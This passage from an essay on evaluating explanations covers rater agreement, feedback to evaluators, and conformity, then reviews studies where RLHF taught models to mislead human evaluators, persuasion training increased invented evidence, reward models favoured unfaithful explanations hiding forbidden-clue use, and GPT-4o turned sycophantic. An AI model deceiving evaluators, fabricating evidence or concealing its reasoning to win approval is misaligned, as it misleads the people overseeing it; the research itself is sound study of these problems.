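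agreement = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

If two equally accurate researchers agree 77% of the time, each would be right about 87% of the time. A model that agrees with one of them 60% of the time would then be right about 64% of the time. A perfect model would agree with that researcher about 87% of the time, well above the 77% agreement between the two researchers.

But the researchers all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and they may share mistaken ideas about which research is promising. If shared errors meant that the labels were right only 60% of the time, a perfect model would also score 60%. A mediocre model could get the same score with good labels. Changing the order of two proposals can help separate these cases, because a model that then picks the other proposal must be wrong once, whichever proposal is better.

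A judge can also learn to match one rater's preferences without matching other raters' any better. *TIGER* (2026) trained copies of the same language model on ratings of research ideas by five different evaluators, three AI models and two people labelled "PhD". The copy trained on ratings from Haiku, an AI model, agreed with Haiku on 92% of pairs but with the second PhD on only 46%. The copy trained on the second PhD's ratings agreed with that person on 80%. The 92% is higher because Haiku's preferences were easier to predict, so it does not show that the first judge was better.

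Some researchers use outcomes instead of experts' preferences. Baig and colleagues mention tests that score research taste by citations, publication or the results of later experiments. Citations and publication still depend on what other researchers like, but an experiment can show that the experts were wrong. So when an experiment could settle the question, organisers should not treat a model's low agreement with experts as a sign of poor judgement.

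When there are no outcomes, organisers can at least make agreement harder. Two judges will agree on easy cases whatever their quality, so *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared two automated judges on tasks where they disagreed. People sided with the judge that used a detailed rubric on 63% of the disputed pairs. With only ten tasks, that could be chance (p = .109). An ordinary comparison would have hidden this uncertainty by including many easy cases on which the judges agreed.

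Organisers should also check whether a judge can separate good explanations from bad ones or is just lenient or harsh with all of them. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 real research proposals with labels based on reviewers' opinions, to test whether language models can judge if a method is viable before anyone carries it out. If a judge passes too many weak proposals, a stricter prompt may not help, because it could make the judge reject more good proposals as well as more bad ones. After changing a prompt, organisers should therefore count both the good and the bad proposals that the judge rejects.

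In practice, people may not ask for even this much. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, five of them at large technology companies, where automated judges were almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text. Several found the scores hard to interpret. One said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." This is a reasonable way to catch absurd scores, but people who trust only the scores they agree with can't use a judge to find their own mistakes.

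Hossain and colleagues built a tool that shows the evidence behind each score. One of its measures scores explanations of a model's answers about pictures. It turns an explanation's claims into questions and has another model check them against the picture. A user who sees a score of 0.5 can look up which claims failed and whether the checker misread the picture. In a study, 16 participants found more possible problems when using this tool than when using a spreadsheet-like display. But the tool's measure of coverage favors long explanations. It counts how many relevant things in the picture an explanation mentions, so mentioning more of them can raise the score but never lower it.

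### Wording and reported opinions

A judge that matches experts well may stop doing so when the request changes. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three commercial models that return a choice or a score without written reasoning. They collected 702,000 judgements of jokes, helpful answers and summaries, and varied the request but kept the texts the same. They did not test explanations, but the same changes could occur in any evaluation.

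Some requests included the invented claim that 80% of previous readers had preferred one text and 20% the other. When the researchers swapped these figures, the model Perplexity Decider changed its choice of joke in 40% of pairs, although its instructions were to judge only the texts. When they repeated a request without changes, it switched its choice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs, so an organiser who checked only whether it repeated its choices would have found almost nothing wrong.

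Information about the author mattered too. The model Clef Flash gave a summary 32 percentage points more probability when the request attributed it to a person and the other summary to an AI than when the labels were swapped. The form of the question had a similarly large effect. Clef Flash agreed with people 74% of the time when asked which of two summaries was better, but about 51% of the time when Agrawal and Mamidi asked which was worse and took the other one as its preference.

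It is sometimes reasonable for a judge to use other readers' opinions. If most people laugh at a joke, that is good evidence that it is funny. But an organiser usually wants an automated judge to give an opinion independent of the panel's. If the request includes the panel's ratings, the judge may repeat them, and the organiser may mistake this for confirmation that the panel was right.

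## What feedback does to an evaluator's judgement

Organisers can score an evaluator against cases with known answers, resolved forecasts or the rest of a panel. Whether the score improves the evaluator's judgement depends on how well the standard used tracks the quality of explanations, how soon evaluators hear the result, and whether they can tell from it what to change.

### When experience produces skill

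In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein say that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, where some cues reliably indicate what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. They had set out to map a long disagreement about expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed, although Klein had studied fire commanders who chose well without comparing options and Kahneman had studied professionals whose confident judgements were often wrong.

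Nurses in neonatal intensive care work in a regular environment and get feedback on their judgements. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. Stock traders don't have a regular environment, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

The EQM results show that rationales contain only weak cues to a forecast's accuracy. Poor feedback is a bigger problem for people who judge explanations. Kahneman and Klein describe intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but whose feedback on long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Many evaluators of explanations never get any feedback.

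Kahneman and Klein argue that people usually find simple, strong cues if they get enough practice and rapid feedback, but that statistical analysis is better at finding weak cues and applies them more consistently. This suggests that organisers can analyse thousands of cases and tell evaluators which cues they find, and shouldn't expect evaluators to discover for themselves what makes an explanation good.

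Evaluators may not believe the feedback they get. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling that he understood each candidate. An evaluator with a bad score could likewise accept that their ratings are generally poor but still trust their view of the explanation in front of them. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence is an unreliable guide because it often reflects how well the information fits together, not how good it is. A coherent but badly supported explanation might therefore make an evaluator especially sure of a wrong rating.

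### Kind and wicked settings

Frequent, prompt feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He diagnosed patients by feeling their tongues, but his hands were spreading the disease, so his predictions kept coming true.

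Hogarth had earlier called such settings "wicked", meaning that feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" setting, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the judgements responsible for them. The 2015 paper makes the difference more precise by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they later judge. Its examples come from hiring, but each has a counterpart in judging explanations.

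| Setting | How the learning cases relate to the later cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | They match exactly | The features that an evaluator learns to look for always identify the sound explanations |
| Kind | They match apart from random error | An evaluator learns from resolved forecasts that are typical of those they will judge |
| Wicked | Some later cases are missing from the learning cases | A funder sees results only from the proposals it accepted |
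| Wicked | Some learning cases no longer occur | A journal starts to reject weak papers before review, but reviewers keep habits they learned on weak papers |
| Wicked | The judgement changes the outcome | Proposals that a funder likes get more money and better staff, so they succeed more often |
| Wicked | They have nothing relevant in common | An evaluator learns to match a panel's liking for length where length is unrelated to quality |

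Feedback on more cases reduces random error but doesn't correct a systematic mismatch. For example, a funder with results from a thousand accepted proposals still doesn't know how the rejected ones would have turned out. It could find out only by accepting a few that it would normally reject.

Organisers can build a kind setting deliberately. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched simulated outcomes one after another before answering probability problems that most people get wrong. Their answers were quite accurate. Organisers can give evaluators similar experience by using cases with known answers, where they can provide the correct verdict immediately. The setting remains kind only if those cases resemble the explanations that nobody can check.

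### Three messages about one rating

If an evaluator gave 4 out of 5 to the rationale for the 2% forecast on North Korea, the type of feedback would determine what the organiser could tell them.

Outcome feedback would be "The talks did not resume", which leaves open whether the reasons for the forecast were sound.

An example of performance feedback would be "You have rated 40 explanations whose quality we know, and your ratings were 1.3 points off on average." It covers many cases, so luck affects it less, but the evaluator still doesn't know which habit to change.

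An example of cognitive feedback is "You give longer rationales higher ratings. Last season, length had almost no relation to accuracy. Flat statements of certainty went with larger errors, but they hardly affect your ratings." The evaluator can use this on the next rationale. It is also the hardest kind of feedback to produce, because someone must first find out what predicts success.

### Why single outcomes teach slowly

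Suppose an evaluator reads pairs of rationales, picks the sounder one in each pair, and later learns which forecast was more accurate. Suppose also that, because of luck, the sounder rationale comes with the more accurate forecast only 60% of the time. Over 25 pairs, a perfect judge will appear to be wrong about 10 times, and someone who tosses a coin 12 or 13 times.

Over 25 cases, the coin does at least as well as the perfect judge about 28% of the time. Even a person who always picks the worse rationale gets the higher score about 15% of the time. It takes nearly 200 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the perfect judge is better than a coin.

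Learning which features matter takes longer still. Suppose that when only one of two rationales cites a past case, that rationale is the sounder one 80% of the time. It will go with the better forecast in only

(0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 56%

of pairs, and reliably detecting such a small advantage takes more than 500 of them. An evaluator who reads ten such pairs a week would need about a year, and would have to keep count.

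Evaluators who react to each result as it comes could do worse, because a few apparent mistakes in a row could easily lead them to give up a good habit. Even a perfect judge has about a two in three chance of seeing three apparent mistakes in a row at some point in 25 cases.

Learning from outcomes can be hard even when luck plays no part. Adelman (1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback on judgement tasks. When the subject matter gave no hint about how the task worked, people performed better with cognitive feedback, even if the task was perfectly predictable. Someone who hears only the answer still has to work out which of several features produced it.

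### Telling evaluators what predicts success

Cognitive feedback has several parts, and Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested which of them helps. They had 133 students predict how many games major-league baseball teams would win. A week later the students came back, received feedback and repeated the task. The researchers had randomly assigned them to five groups:

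- The first group learned how the available cues related to the number of wins.
- The second learned how their own predictions had depended on the cues.
- The third received both kinds of information.
- The fourth received both, and also learned how their own use of the cues related to the way the task worked.
- The fifth received no feedback.

All three groups that learned what predicts wins did better than the group without feedback, but the students who learned only about their own predictions never did. Teaching students both brought no further gain over teaching them only what predicts wins, although with about 27 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest one.

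The 2026 analysis of tournament ratings showed that raters gave length far more weight than it deserved, and organisers could tell raters this. None of the trials in this section tested such a message, and the tournament's raters never received it, since the analysis came years after they had finished. The baseball experiment is the closest evidence, and it suggests that the useful part of the message is that length did not predict accuracy. An organiser who has only the ratings can tell raters only that their ratings follow word count, and the experiment gives little reason to expect much from this alone.

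Feedback may be more useful to evaluators who reward length than it was to students who relied heavily on one baseball statistic. The students could not tell whether the reliance they learned about was a mistake, whereas the evaluators may already know that a longer explanation is not necessarily better and may not have realised that they were rewarding length.

Evaluators might also overreact and mark long texts down, although length should have had a weight of about zero in the tournament data and longer texts may be better in other settings. An organiser who sends the message should therefore check whether later ratings match quality more closely, as well as whether they correlate less with word count.

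Telling evaluators about their own habits could also make them more consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they used the same cues consistently. An organiser could similarly point out ratings that depart from an evaluator's usual pattern and ask the evaluator to reconsider them. But if that pattern is mainly a preference for longer explanations, the evaluator would only apply that bias more consistently.

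### Trials of feedback and training

The best-known review of feedback research, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 measured effects on many kinds of task, not just judging. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well when it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. If so, telling an evaluator "you ranked 14th of 20 evaluators" is riskier than saying "you missed the gap between the evidence and the conclusion in explanation 12".

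Frame-of-reference training, developed for managers who rate employees, keeps attention on the task. Trainees learn what each criterion means and which behaviour belongs at each level of the scale. They then rate practice examples and hear how their ratings compare with experts' ratings and why. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Woehr and Huffcutt found an average gain in accuracy of 0.83 standard deviations, and Roch and colleagues found a gain of 0.50 in a 2012 update. Both gains are substantial, but researchers usually define accuracy in these studies as closeness to the experts' ratings, so if the experts prefer long explanations, trainees will learn to prefer them too.

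Results for journal reviewers are weaker. The *BMJ* reviewers who missed most of the nine errors planted in each paper were in a randomised trial of training, published by Schroter and colleagues in 2004. One group attended a workshop, another worked through a self-teaching package, and a control group did neither. On the next paper, the trained groups found about three errors on average and the control group about two. Six months later, the advantage was no longer apparent.

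Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper contained major errors, so the trial can't show whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher. Including some sound papers would have made it possible to tell.

Callaham and colleagues reported two randomised trials in 2002 in which editors at an emergency-medicine journal sent reviewers written feedback. The feedback did not improve the reviewers' later reviews.

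In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested automated feedback in a much larger trial at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference with 44,831 reviews. They randomly selected about half of the reviews for feedback. Within about an hour of receiving a selected review, a system built from five language model calls checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system typically sent the reviewer three or four suggestions, which only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. Reviewers were free to ignore them.

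Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. In a blind comparison, researchers judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. Reviews selected for feedback also led to longer discussions between reviewers and authors.

The 80 words are a poor measure of the effect because reviewers chose whether to revise, and those who submitted early were more likely to do so. It is fairer to compare everyone selected for feedback with everyone not selected. Reviews grew by 21 words among those selected and by 7 among the rest, so being selected added about 14 words. That figure includes many reviewers who ignored the suggestions and some who received none.

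Some of the preference for the revised reviews could come from their length. In the NeurIPS experiment, padding alone raised the scores that experienced reviewers gave to a review. However, that padding added far more text than the ICLR revisions did, and the ICLR system prompted reviewers for specifics rather than repetition.

Thakkar and colleagues gave reviewers suggestions about a review they had just written, which they could then edit. Organisers of a feedback loop usually want reviewers to write better reviews of later papers without help, but the trial did not measure this. It also did not measure whether reviewers had judged the first paper correctly. Reviewers who received feedback were more likely to change their scores after hearing from the authors, but we can't tell whether those changes were improvements without a correct score for each paper.

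### Evaluators of AI output

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a feedback loop in use at Meta. Human reviewers and an automated judge decide whether AI agents have served businesses' customers properly and, if not, whether the agent or missing information was to blame. Each labels a sampled conversation without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides, and expert annotators audit a sample of those decisions. The organisers use the audits to correct reviewers, rewrite guidelines and improve the judge. They also slip cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work.

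Luo and Gao measure quality with the net detection rate:

net detection rate = share of real problems flagged − share of other cases flagged

The score is the share of real problems a reviewer flags minus the share of other cases they flag. A reviewer who flags 80% of real problems and 30% of other cases scores 0.5, and one who flags cases at random scores 0. When the organisers first compared the judge with the audited labels, it scored −0.022 at detecting failures caused by the agent. By then the judge had been in use for more than a year, and the usual checks on its separate parts had looked acceptable.

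Over the next four and a half months, the judge's score on that measure rose by 0.55, and its scores on three others rose by 0.17 to 0.28. The human reviewers' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Both sets of scores then levelled off for ten weeks, and the judge lost some of its gain on one measure.

The study does not show that feedback taught the reviewers anything. It had no control group, and the published series covers one agent in one location. Guidelines, training, the judge and the audit sample all changed during the period. The organisers also reassigned more than 70 reviewers based on regular tests, so the average could have risen because weaker reviewers moved to other work. In the later data, the reviewers' labels eventually matched all the audited ones, which Luo and Gao treat as a failure of measurement rather than perfect performance.

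Practice alone seems to do less. *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) had 37 people follow written directions through virtual buildings. Some directions came from AI models, and others came from people or contained deliberate mistakes. The group made 11,886 attempts, about 320 each, and their average performance stayed flat. The study measured how well people followed the routes, not how accurately they rated the directions, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluators.

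Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from factual accuracy to pacing. These experts first rated the videos blind. They then saw an automated judge's score and reasons for each rating, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with scores that were wrong by at least two points. They warned the experts that the judge could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

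On items without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Their agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from .38 to .50.

The improvement in accuracy is smaller than it looks. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the judge's comments, which could have pulled them towards the judge's view. The gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 when measured against references based only on the experts' blind ratings. No group rated the videos twice without seeing the judge's feedback, so some of the gain could also be due to practice.

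The experts were fairly good at noticing planted errors, clearly disagreeing with 44% of them compared with 10% of the judge's correct scores. But they seldom changed their own ratings, revising 17% when the judge's score was correct and 21% when it was a planted error. Whether they noticed a problem was largely separate from whether they revised a rating, so an organiser who looks only at revised ratings will miss much of what evaluators have noticed.

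### How feedback makes evaluators conform

Agreement in that study may have increased simply because all 12 experts saw the same score from the same judge. When people adjust their ratings towards the same number, their ratings become closer to each other, whether or not the number is right. Feedback based on a panel's own ratings can have the same effect.

For example, the four evaluators on the earlier panel rated the first explanation 5, 5, 4 and 2, although its true quality was 1. Suppose the organiser tells each of them the average of the other three ratings, and each moves their own rating halfway towards that average.

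| Evaluator | First rating | Average of the others | Revised rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| C | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| D | 2 | 4.67 | 3.33 |

The gap between the highest and lowest ratings has shrunk from 3 points to 1. The panel's average is still 4, so it is as wrong as before. D, who was 1 point off, is now off by 2.33. The organiser also no longer sees the large disagreement that might have prompted someone to reread the explanation.

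Conformity also makes reliability statistics misleading. If raters' scores correlate more highly because the raters copied one another, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a higher reliability for their average, even though the panel has no new information.

Agreement can fall when evaluators improve. Luo and Gao note that this happens when reviewers who had called nearly everything negative begin to detect more positive cases. Suppose 10 of 100 explanations are flawed and every evaluator passes all 100. They agree perfectly and have a net detection rate of 0. After training, each evaluator catches 7 of the 10 flawed explanations and wrongly flags 5 of the 90 sound ones. The net detection rate rises to 0.64, but if their errors are independent, two evaluators will agree only about 86% of the time. Feedback that rewarded agreement would push them back towards passing everything.

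Qualified experts can agree unanimously and still be wrong. One video in the study by Dong and colleagues said that cells copy their DNA in the first phase of meiosis, when they do so before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated it blind, but the automated judge identified the mistake. Feedback based on agreement among the experts would have told all 12 that they had judged the explanation well.

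Organisers can limit conformity by recording a blind rating before evaluators see anyone else's opinion. Luo and Gao's loop and the *EduPanel* study both did this. The blind ratings record the panel's original disagreements, and the organiser can compare them with the revised ratings to see who changed their rating and in which direction. An organiser who wants independent opinions should average the blind ratings and use the revised ones to study the effect of the discussion.

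Blind ratings only partly solve the problem, because evaluators apply what they learned from earlier feedback to the next batch. If D hears every month that their ratings are far from the panel's, D may start giving long explanations higher marks even when rating alone. Preventing this requires comparing evaluators with something other than the panel, such as cases with known answers. None of the trials described here compared feedback based on agreement with feedback based on known answers, so they can't show how strongly real panels conform.

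### A feedback report for evaluators

Suppose an evaluator has rated 60 explanations, including 20 with known answers and ten that appeared twice. The organiser also has many resolved forecasts with rationales of the same kind. The evaluator could receive the following report.

| Part of the report | Example message | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What predicts success | "In past forecasts, length had almost no relation to accuracy. Flat certainty went with larger errors." | Helped students predict baseball results; not tested in these trials with explanations |
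| What your ratings follow | "Your ratings rise with length and hardly respond to flat certainty." | No benefit on its own in the baseball experiment |
| Mistakes on known cases | "You gave explanation 12 a 4. Its evidence covers adults, but its conclusion covers children too." | Resembles frame-of-reference training, which brings ratings closer to experts' |
| Score on known cases | "You caught 8 of the 10 flawed explanations and passed 7 of the 10 sound ones." | Part of Luo and Gao's loop, which had no control group |
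| Consistency | "You gave three of the ten repeated explanations ratings at least two points apart." | Not tested in these trials |
| Disagreements | "You and a colleague differed widely on explanations 3, 21 and 40. Please read them again." | Not tested in these trials |

The report begins with what predicts success because this is the kind of cognitive feedback with the best experimental support, although the experiment was about baseball. Comments on particular mistakes come before the overall score because they show the evaluator what to do differently. The score needs a warning that, with only ten flawed cases, a fall from 8 to 6 next month may be due to chance.

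The report leaves out the evaluator's rank, which would draw attention to the person rather than the explanations, and their distance from the panel's average, which would encourage conformity. The report also leaves out the results of individual forecasts because the organiser can make better use of them in the statistics on what predicts success, though evaluators will be curious about them.

Organisers can start using such a report now and collect better evidence themselves. They could randomly assign some evaluators to receive only their score, others only the facts about what predicts success, and others both, with a control group that receives nothing until the study ends. Everyone would then rate new explanations blind, some of them in padded versions. A smaller gap in ratings between padded and original versions would show that the message about length had worked. The new batch should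 also contain known-answer cases without padding, to check that evaluators have become better at judging explanations and not just more suspicious of long ones. The *BMJ* trial is a reason to repeat the test after six months.

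## When authors learn what evaluators reward

Both authors and evaluators see the ratings. When prizes, grants or contracts depend on them, authors have a reason to find out what earns a high rating and do more of it. Evaluators then judge texts unlike those they learned from, and a feature that used to indicate quality can stop doing so.

### A signal that stops working

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Suppose 100 forecasters each write one rationale. Half are careful and look at the evidence before choosing a probability, while the other half choose first and justify it afterwards. Before anyone knows how the organiser scores rationales, 40 of the careful forecasters and 10 of the careless ones cite a base rate. A rationale that cites one therefore has an 80% chance of coming from a careful forecaster, and a rationale without one has a 20% chance.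 An organiser who awards a point for citing a base rate separates the two groups quite well.

The organiser then publishes the scoring rule and pays bonuses for high scores. On the North Korean question, forecasters can cite a base rate by writing one sentence about how rarely stalled talks resume, so all 100 do. Every rationale now earns the point, and each has a 50% chance of coming from a careful forecaster, the same as before the organiser read it.

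The rule can still improve forecasts even though it no longer ranks forecasters. A careless forecaster who looks up a base rate to earn the point may notice that it is far below their own 30% and lower their forecast. But someone can choose a forecast first and then pick a set of past cases that agrees with it. The organiser could award the point only if the past cases are comparable, which is harder to fake but also harder to judge.

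### Training AI models on approval

AI models can adapt in the same way during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements. They then adjust the original model to get higher predicted ratings. The model gains approval by becoming more correct if evaluators can recognise correct answers, but otherwise it can gain just as much by becoming more convincing.

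*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on general preferences from a public chatbot site. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few such tests.

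The evaluators were 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering and 10 students who knew Python. The first group had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
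|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval did not come from better answers. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain it either. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first test. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

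### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The training process had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models never received the passages, so they had no way to check whether an answer was right. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

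Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three conditions, questions with the general reward. They supplied full passages, used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, but they still did not see the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the full passages, but other changes may have removed the original pattern.

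In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers said that withholding the passages from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long source, and that cutting long texts is common in training. The critics answered that the original paper had not mentioned either choice.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands. But the original experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect when the reward model can check the answer. It is more relevant to explanations without ground truth, where the people or models giving rewards usually can't check whether an explanation is correct.

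The critics also accept that training on users' approval has led real products to mislead people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's responses that received the top rating, to more than 80%. In a test about marketplace products, the same training also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

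### Invented evidence and hidden reasons

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. An AI juror stated its probability of convicting, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much that probability rose. When the juror started at 10%, training one of the models increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points, but also increased the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. The same AI model served as juror and separately counted the invented claims, so the counts may be imprecise, but the increase is large.

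The researchers then tried to make the prosecutor invent fewer claims. Teaching it to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at spotting them but hardly changed how often it used dishonest or coercive tactics. Deducting reward for each such tactic worked much better, cutting their number by 57%, but the model's persuasiveness then improved by only 27%.

Training can also make an explanation less faithful when the answer is right. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested a model on two tasks. In one, it had to choose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned an occupation, without relying on gender stereotypes. In the other, it was given algebra problems with their solutions and told not to use the solutions. On the algebra task, a reward model gave high scores to correct answers that did not mention the solution and lower scores to those that acknowledged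 using it. The reward model received only the text, so it could not distinguish answers produced without the solution from answers that used it without saying so.

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether an answer depended on the forbidden clue by removing that clue, either the solution or the occupation, and checking whether the answer changed. They called an explanation unfaithful if the answer depended on the clue but the explanation didn't mention it. On the pronoun task, training with the larger of two reward models raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%, while the smaller one left it at about 13%.

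Before the reward model scored the responses, the researchers corrected any that had depended on the clue by adding an admission. This lowered the share to 10.7% with the larger reward model and 8.0% with the smaller one. On algebra, it made no clear difference with the larger model (28.3% against 27.2%). An organiser can use this correction only after guessing which clue to remove.

### Are AI judges easier to please?

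None of these studies gave the same padded explanations to both people and AI judges, so they can't show which of the two favour length more. Relative to the spread of scores, padding raised people's ratings in the NeurIPS experiment more than it raised GPT-4o's in the test by Xu and colleagues. But the NeurIPS padding repeated sensible text instead of adding meaningless sentences, which may explain the larger effect.

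AI judges can be misled by evidence that looks authoritative. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 correctly rejected 95.3% of the hardest false claims when it saw no fabricated evidence. When it saw fabricated evidence that had been refined over five rounds, it rejected only 24.6%. The study did not measure how many people the same evidence would have fooled.

Some corrections change the evaluator, which in *RewardExplainer* (2026) is a reward model. The paper describes a system that edits responses, measures how the reward model's scores change and uses the results to identify its biases. Correcting those biases made the reward model harder to exploit while largely preserving its general ability.

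Warning evaluators about misleading tactics may also help. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini simulating American adults. Knowledge of the tactics helped the simulated adults tell true claims from false ones, most of all where they reported the least factual basis for their judgements. Evaluators of explanations often have little factual basis for theirs, but a simulation is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

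### Secrecy, fresh cases and later payment

An organiser can slow authors' efforts to learn what evaluators reward by keeping the scoring criteria secret or changing them every season. Secrecy works poorly if authors can submit two versions of an explanation and compare the scores. AI judges can make this especially easy. One of the models that Agrawal and Mamidi tested almost never changed its choice when a request was repeated. With a judge that consistent, a single comparison will usually show whether it prefers the edited version.

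Keeping only the test questions secret may not be enough either. The organisers of the HotpotQA ranking did this, but Schuff and colleagues still found that scores matched human ratings less well among later systems. Secret criteria also prevent honest authors from learning how to improve and rejected applicants from checking whether the organiser treated them fairly. Changing the criteria every season makes scores hard to compare between seasons.

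Organisers can also give evaluators new cases with known answers, in which the rationales copy authors' latest habits, such as citing irrelevant base rates. A few cases are enough to reveal a large bias, but someone has to write and check new ones whenever authors change their approach.

Evaluators may need replacing too if they have followed an explanation through many drafts. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for solving open mathematical problems in which one AI component writes proofs and another criticises them. On one problem, a critic that had seen earlier drafts accepted incomplete versions seven times. A new critic rejected all of them, and human referees later judged the solution incomplete. Critics can also be too strict. On another problem, the critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees considered correct and in need of only minor revisions.

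When outcomes eventually become known, an organiser can pay authors for accuracy instead of ratings. Suppose each forecaster receives $100 minus 100 times their Brier score. In the earlier example of an event with a 10% chance, the careful forecaster who says 10% earns $91 on average, and the careless one who says 30% earns $87. The extra $4 may not cover the extra work, and the payment difference on a single question has a standard deviation of $12. The organiser can raise the stakes, which exposes authors to more risk, or pay for accuracy over a whole season, which makes them wait longer for their money.

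Paying for accuracy also doesn't ensure a faithful explanation. In the algebra experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, a model that secretly copied the solution would have earned the full accuracy payment.

### Adding a critic

If an author has an incentive to hide weaknesses, an organiser can give someone else an incentive to find them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a user study in which half of the AI answers were wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when participants saw arguments both for and against each answer, and very high when they saw only supporting arguments.

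In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports experiments with 507 people on topics few would know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group had a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

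The debate group started well below 50%, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance. In a separate condition where people later discussed the debate, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read it, but that increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate may therefore help people, but the improvement could be much smaller than 16 points.

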